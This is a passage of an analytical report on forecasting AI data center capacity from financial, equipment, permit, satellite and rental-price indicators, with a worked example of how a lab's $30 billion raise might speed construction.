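The cost of backing out should be judged relative to the cost of the project. The $100,000 study fee for a Texas grid connection is about $3 for every $1 million that a one-gigawatt site costs. A turbine deposit of a few hundred million dollars is a much stronger commitment, but a shortage weakens it. GE Vernova's new gas contracts cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of last year, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. A buyer who put down 10% a year ago might be able to resell the turbine slot without a loss, if the contract allows it.

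The lead times in this table are rough estimates, measured from the day an outsider could first see the figure to the day the capacity starts running.

| Indicator | Lead time | Cost to fake or cancel | Double counting | Revisions | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a raise | 1–2 years or more | High to fake, but the lab can spend the money on anything | Some, when suppliers invest | Instalments can change | Poor |
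| Press announcement | 1–5 years | Almost none | Common | Frequent | Poor for single sites |
| Purchase commitment | 1–3 years | High if the buyer can't cancel | Overlaps with RPO | Totals jump when definitions change | Mixed |
| RPO | 1–3 years | High for most contracts | Overlaps with purchase commitments | Few | Mixed; delays can raise it |
| Leases not yet commenced | 1–3 years | High | Some | Few | Fair for buildings, poor for dates |
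| Supply commitments | 3–24 months | High | Overlaps with suppliers' order books | Rise with prices | Good at Nvidia, for one year |
| Packaging and memory capacity | 6–24 months | High | Little | Factory dates slip | Useful as a ceiling |
| Monthly sales in Taiwan | 1–4 months | High | Heavy along the supply chain | Few | Untested |
| Turbine and transformer orders | 2–5 years | Moderate to high | Some, through speculative slots | Delivery dates move | Untested |
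| Air permits | 6–24 months | Moderate | Little | Applicants amend them | Better at ruling capacity out |
| Chip shipments | 1–6 months | High | Little, at a single stage | Estimates change | Good for totals, poor for locations |
| Images of roofs and chillers | Up to 5 months | High | Little | Sizes and dates change | Best, with errors of a few months |
| US construction spending | Up to about a year | High | Little | Can be several points | Untested |
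| GPU rental prices | None | Low | Little | Index makers recalculate | Measures shortage, not capacity |

No indicator does well on every test. Most of the earliest ones are ambiguous or require little commitment, and by the time the most reliable ones appear, it is too late to change construction plans.

### The missing statistical study

There appears to be no published statistical study that relates these series to later data center capacity. A simple one would estimate

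growth in capacity opened in quarter t = a + b × growth in the indicator in quarter t − k + error

for several lags k, and then check whether the result predicted quarters that the researchers had left out. The current boom has lasted only about 15 quarters, and nearly every series has risen throughout. Two figures that both triple every year will correlate closely even if neither affects the other. Using growth rates avoids some of that problem, but 15 quarters are too few to choose among many indicators and lags.

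The closest evidence comes from SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, in which the satellite company tested its own forecasts. It used 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that the research firm IIR Energy expected in September 2025 to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts opened on time.

SynMax used its images to predict an earliest, a median and a latest opening date for each project. For 12 projects, the reported opening date was earlier than SynMax's earliest date, and 11 of those were late. For another 39, the reported date fell between the earliest and the median, and 31 were late. A forecaster who called every project late would have been right about half the gigawatts, so the 79% success rate in the second group is a smaller improvement than it seems.

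The test also needs to show that projects with believable dates opened on time. SynMax doesn't report this, but its figures allow an estimate. Projects totaling 7.5 gigawatts were scheduled to open before SynMax's median dates, and 5.2 gigawatts of that capacity was late. The other 3.5 gigawatts had later dates, and only about 0.3 gigawatts of it can have been late. If that is right, 69% of the capacity in the first group slipped, compared with 9% in the second, which is a strong result.

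Besides SynMax's commercial interest, there are two reasons to be careful with its analysis. It counts 100 projects with dates before the median, but the two groups that should make up that total contain only 51. It also measures when construction ends, which isn't the same as when chips start running.

SynMax puts less emphasis on another result of the test, which is that about 10 gigawatts opened in total by June and roughly half came from projects that weren't on the September list. A forecast based only on the reported dates would have been 11 gigawatts, which is close because the missing projects made up for the late ones. A list of announcements can therefore give a decent total while being wrong about half of the sites on it. Relying on the two errors to cancel out again would be risky.

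### Forecasts that came true, and some that didn't

Epoch AI's February 2026 forecast of first-quarter hyperscaler spending was the most accurate early indicator, at $155.1 billion against an actual $156.1 billion. The forecast was easier than that accuracy suggests, because the quarter was already under way and Epoch AI knew that hyperscalers had spent $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. A forecast of no growth would have missed by 10%.

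The forecasts for the whole year are a harder test. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended the trend of about 70% annual growth to project $770 billion in capex for 2026, more than companies or analysts then expected. The Wall Street consensus compiled by Goldman Sachs was $527 billion after the autumn 2025 earnings reports. In February, the companies' own plans totaled $660 billion to $690 billion, according to *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026). By August, the consensus had risen to $777 billion, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. These figures may cover slightly different groups of companies, but the five that Epoch AI tracks had spent $556.9 billion by the end of September, more than the first consensus for the full year.

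A simple trend line predicted spending better than the analysts did, but some of that spending covered higher prices rather than additional equipment. Sada El-Balad's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تدفع الإنفاق على إنشاء مراكز البيانات بأمريكا* reports that Microsoft and Meta raised their spending estimates partly because components, especially memory, had become more expensive.

SemiAnalysis has made more specific predictions. It warned clients before CoreWeave's third-quarter 2025 results that Core Scientific would deliver data centers late. The warning was correct, but it followed a satellite image from October 29, so it came at most a few weeks before the results. Core Scientific had already moved its dates more than once. It first planned to begin deliveries in the first half of 2025, and its second-quarter filing mentioned delays. The image mainly added evidence that even the year-end target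 would be missed.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that SemiAnalysis predicted companies would sign about $35 billion of remaining performance obligations (RPO) by the first quarter of 2026. They don't give the final figure, so outsiders can't check the forecast. SemiAnalysis used signs of data center construction to predict the contracts. If that method works, RPO is sometimes a late indicator, because the buildings are visible before the revenue contract is.

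Another dispute, over how much data center capacity will open in the US in 2026, should be settled soon. SemiAnalysis and IIR Energy both expected 21 gigawatts, while SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers* forecasts 14 to 16. SynMax says it has made that forecast since January, but in April its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) put the likely total at around 10 gigawatts, out of over 30 gigawatts across nearly 600 projects that claimed a 2026 date. The two reports may count different things, but without a fixed definition of "likely", a forecaster could claim success with almost any outcome between 10 and 16 gigawatts.

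All three firms choose which of their forecasts to publicize. A proper record would list every prediction with its date, including the bad ones.

### Why a delay can make RPO rise

A capital raise is good evidence that a lab can pay for compute, but weak evidence of when it will build. Anthropic's cash barely changed over the summer of 2026 because its customers' payments covered its compute. A signed contract after the raise is much better evidence, as long as the lab can't cancel it cheaply and isn't taking over someone else's chips.

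Press announcements are weaker still. By June 2026, 90% of the 583 data center projects that companies announced in 2025 hadn't reached construction, according to GlobalData's figures in MEED. Planning can easily take a year or more, but 149 projects announced in 2023 hadn't started either, and GlobalData rated only 31 of the 2025 projects as highly likely to go ahead. Established companies also change their dates. In December 2025, Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028.

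RPO is harder to fake, because it comes from signed contracts in audited companies. It can still mislead in an odd way:

change in RPO = new contracts − revenue delivered − cancellations

Suppose a cloud company has $100 billion of RPO, signs $20 billion of new contracts and delivers $15 billion of service. Its RPO rises to $105 billion. If power shortages cut deliveries in half, its RPO rises to $112.5 billion instead. An investor who reads RPO as a forecast of capacity would be more optimistic about the company in the second case, when shortages are delaying its deliveries.

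Microsoft had about $80 billion of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of power, according to Patience. The orders were real demand, but they didn't indicate when the capacity would be ready. The total for leases not yet commenced has the same problem, because it includes a late building until the landlord hands it over.

One advantage of leases over RPO is that each lease refers to a particular building. Oracle's deliveries picked up in the summer of 2026, less than a year after its lease total jumped, but some of the delivered buildings, including those at Abilene, were under construction before the jump. Forecasters can best use a lease total by finding out which sites it includes and then looking for those sites in permits and images.

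### Chips on order and chips on trucks

Nvidia's supply commitments were a good early indicator of its costs in the one year that allows a fair comparison. In January 2026, it had committed $95.2 billion to its suppliers. Its forecasts now imply revenue of about $424 billion for the fiscal year that began then. At a gross margin of around 75%, the goods sold would cost about $106 billion, so the commitments equaled about 90% of that year's costs. Some of the commitments were due after that year, so the match is partly luck.

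Customers' forecasts were less reliable. In August, customers forecast a doubling, while Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had supply for about 70% growth. Anyone who planned data centers around the customers' forecast would have expected nearly a fifth more chips than Nvidia could supply.

Supply commitments are reported in dollars, so changes in memory prices distort them as a measure of chip volume. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by spring 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A forecaster should convert the commitments into numbers of chips where possible, or at least check how much of any increase is due to price.

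Packaging and memory capacity limit how many chips can be made. If memory makers can produce 80 million stacks in a year and each accelerator needs eight, nobody can ship more than 10 million accelerators, however many are ordered. SynMax treats advanced packaging as the limit on what can open in 2026, which is one reason its forecast is below 21 gigawatts. The approach is sound but needs constant updating. Memory now seems to be the tighter limit, so a model that includes only packaging would probably set the ceiling too high.

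Once chips ship, the uncertainty about timing falls to a few months, though chips may still wait much longer for a building. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers got Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation. Forecasting electricity demand requires the number of chips and their wattage, not H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments grew about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster.

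Taiwanese manufacturers publish their sales within days of the end of each month, so these figures are the fastest public source on AI hardware. They are also easy to misread, because a company's total sales can fall while its AI business grows. Foxconn, which assembles both AI servers and iPhones, sold 3.4% less in November 2026 than in October. IT之家's *鸿海精密 11 月销售额达 1.26 万亿新台币创新高，同比增长 49%* (2026) reports that its cloud and networking business grew strongly that month, while phones and computers declined.

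Higher prices can also inflate suppliers' sales. ITEQ, which makes material for circuit boards, more than doubled its November sales from a year earlier, partly because of higher prices, according to 聯合新聞網's *台光電、聯茂 營收雙高*. Its rival Elite Material reported an increase of 226%. Neither increase means that server deliveries grew as much. Server assemblers' sales also vary with the number of racks they ship each month, and the change to Vera Rubin adds delays and mismatched parts, as 聯合新聞網's *11月營收大戲登場！AI供應鏈仍扮要角 法人喊買13檔* notes. An assembler's sales are probably useful only when its server business is separated out and averaged over at least three months. Adding a board maker's sales to an assembler's would count the same server twice.

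### Turbines, transformers and permits

SoftBank's turbine order for Ohio is a strong early signal. It covers slightly less than 8 gigawatts for one site, apparently the campus that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova has already collected more than half of the contract's value and that shipments should pick up in 2028 and 2029. SoftBank would lose a great deal by canceling, and the shipping dates limit how soon the turbines can produce power.

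Most turbine figures are less informative. GE Vernova expects to have at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027, but as little as 90 of that may be firm orders. The rest would be mainly reservations for later slots. The company is now selling slots for 2030, 2031 and 2032. If a lab raises money today and orders a new turbine, the order is therefore evidence about power capacity in 2030 or later, unless the lab buys an earlier slot from someone else.

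Buyers can also order equipment before they know what it will be used for. Chevron bought seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the deal to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Anyone tracking only contracts would have learned about that power about two years later than someone tracking turbine orders. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports that other buyers pay extra for factory slots before they have chosen a site. Such orders are decent evidence that somebody will use the equipment, but they give almost no indication of where.

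Transformer orders are even harder to interpret. A Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. At 128 weeks, a site opening in December 2026 would have needed to order its transformer in about June 2024. But SpaceX opened Colossus 2 eight months after starting construction, so builders evidently have faster routes, such as refurbished equipment, Chinese suppliers or units ordered for another project. Some brokers quoted by POWER deny that there is a real shortage and blame buyers' purchasing habits. A missing transformer order raises doubt about a site but doesn't prove a delay.

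Air permits are public and unusually detailed, but applications may not be approved, and companies change their plans. The backup generators listed in permits are also becoming a less reliable guide to a data center's size. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand, so estimates based on generators would be too low.

Knuhtsen and colleagues separate serious projects from speculative ones by checking for secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. They say a project should have at least two of these, preferably all three, and that the developer should also have ordered the equipment with long delivery times. Project Jupiter, which has land and a chosen power source but no air permit, shows why requiring only two may be too lenient. The rule is more useful for rejecting weak projects than for predicting when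 good ones will be finished.

### Roofs, tents and construction spending

Land clearing is the first sign of construction that a satellite can confirm. SynMax counted just under 35 gigawatts of US projects that had cleared land since April 2025 and treats this as the most that can open through 2027. It estimated that about 2 of the 21 gigawatts in the rival forecast for 2026 had not yet cleared land. But clearing land is cheap compared with the rest of the project, and construction can stop afterwards. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

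A finished roof is much stronger evidence, and Epoch AI assumes by default that computing starts 150 days later. But in 2025 Meta put GPU clusters in large fabric tents while the permanent buildings were still going up, so a forecaster waiting for a conventional roof would have been late. The first tents appeared eight weeks after land clearing. Chillers are a better final check, because the chips can't run without cooling. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another estimate, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

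Images of known sites show only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the total, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. If the database grows by a gigawatt, some of that growth may come from an old site that the researchers have only just found.

Figures for US data center construction spending cover the whole country and count money already spent. Spending reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up about 94% in a year, according to Sada El-Balad. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing equipment, that would pay for close to 9 gigawatts of IT capacity a year. The true figure for AI depends on how much of the spending went to ordinary data centers, which the Census Bureau doesn't report separately.

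Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* explains that the series excludes servers and racks and counts power plants elsewhere. The series is also subject to revision. Growth for the year to June was 46% in Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* and 55.2% in the later figures that Tom's Hardware used, though both correctly showed spending rising. Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October* reports monthly growth of at least 8% for five months in a row, which a revision of that size would not erase.

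Construction spending provides almost no information about a recent raise because companies planned today's work long ago, as Richter (2025) notes in *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings*. Spending in late 2026 mostly reflects decisions from 2025 or earlier.

### What GPU rents can and can't show

Rising GPU rents mean that demand is growing faster than usable supply, but they don't show whether the cause is more customers or delayed data centers. Rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in early 2026, then rose above it within months, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The fall was therefore not a reliable sign of a coming glut.

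Even the size of the rise in rents is uncertain. iXBT reports that H100 rents have risen 54% since January, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise at 35%. Both cite the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and data from Ornn. A misreading may explain the difference, since Asianet Newsable describes a range of 9% to 143% as the gap between current rents and normal depreciation, while iXBT gives the same two numbers as increases since January.

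Past index values can change. Silicon Data (2025) recalculated them when it updated its rental indexes for the A100 and H100. The data is improving, since S&P Global Energy has begun publishing 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia GPUs. These cover on-demand and interruptible rental, but not the multi-year contracts that labs use for most of their compute. Rents are most useful after a large amount of new capacity opens, because if they keep rising, the shortage has continued despite it.

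### Putting the indicators together

The best evidence depends on how far away the capacity is. For capacity two or more years out, there may be nothing to photograph yet, so estimates have to rely mainly on financial figures. The most useful are commitments that the buyer can't cancel, leases on named sites, and supply commitments with a due date. These indicate roughly how much companies intend to build, but the estimate could easily be off by a third.

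Between one and two years out, permits and equipment become more important. A forecaster can start with the leased sites and remove those without power or permits. Equipment orders help only if the supplier has promised delivery within that period, which rules out a new turbine order with a 2031 delivery slot.

In the last months before data centers open, images of roofs and chillers show how much space is nearly ready, and chip shipments show how much hardware can fill it. The lower of the two is the better forecast. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* uses roughly this method, tracking more than 5,000 facilities through property records, permits and images and comparing the total with accelerator shipments.

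Several indicators are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose half of all comparable projects open on time, as in SynMax's test, so the odds are 1 to 1. If an approved air permit is three times as common among projects that open on time as among those that don't, finding one raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Finding chillers on site, if that were equally strong evidence and independent of the permit, would raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But a lab's purchase commitment, its cloud supplier's RPO and the press release about both all come from the same contract, so together they should count as roughly one indicator.

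### A $30 billion raise, month by month

Suppose a lab raises $30 billion, says it will use the money for compute, and then agrees to rent 500 megawatts of IT capacity for five years. At the recent contract rate of $16 million per megawatt per year, it will owe $8 billion a year and $40 billion in total, so the raise covers nearly four years of rent. The site needs 600 to 700 megawatts of facility power.

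The developer already has land, permits and a power connection but couldn't borrow without a tenant. Before the raise, independent forecasters expected the site to open in month 30. That forecast is the most important number because it is the best available estimate of when the site would have opened without the money.

| Months after the raise | What faster building would look like | What would suggest little or no effect |
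|---|---|---|
| 3 | The lab has received most of the cash and signed a contract it can't easily cancel, for a named site that had no other tenant | The lab has only a letter of intent, or has taken over chips that were already running |
| 6 | The developer has closed its loans, paid equipment deposits and cleared the land; the lease appears in a filing | The lease depends on financing that hasn't arrived, or work began on the old schedule before the raise |
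| 12 | Buildings are up, the first roofs are nearly finished and chillers have a delivery date; the chip supplier has confirmed its own | The land is bare, the power source has changed, or another tenant was ready to pay for the same schedule |
| 24 | The full 500 megawatts is running, and other projects have kept their dates | The site is still waiting for power, or it opened by taking chips and workers from other sites |

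The timetable is fast but realistic. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Lake Mariner opened its first building after 12 months. A lab that started without permits or power would need much longer, so an empty field after a year would be weaker evidence of failure.

The three-month and six-month checks mainly show whether the money has reached a project that needed it. A larger RPO at the cloud supplier or a higher valuation for the lab would fit both columns. The 12-month check is the first that can show a change in the construction schedule. If the roofs are complete by month 15, computing would start at about month 20 under Epoch AI's 150-day rule, ten months earlier than the old forecast.

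The last check must include nearby projects. Suppose the lab's site opens in month 20, but its developer hired electricians away from a nearby 200-megawatt project, delaying that project's opening from month 20 to month 30. In month 24, total running capacity is 300 megawatts higher than it would have been without the raise, although the lab has gained 500. By month 31, both sites would have been open even without the raise, so the difference is zero. An observer who looked only at the lab's site would have overestimated the effect in month 24 by two-thirds. Only a forecast for both sites, saved before the money arrived, could have prevented this mistake.
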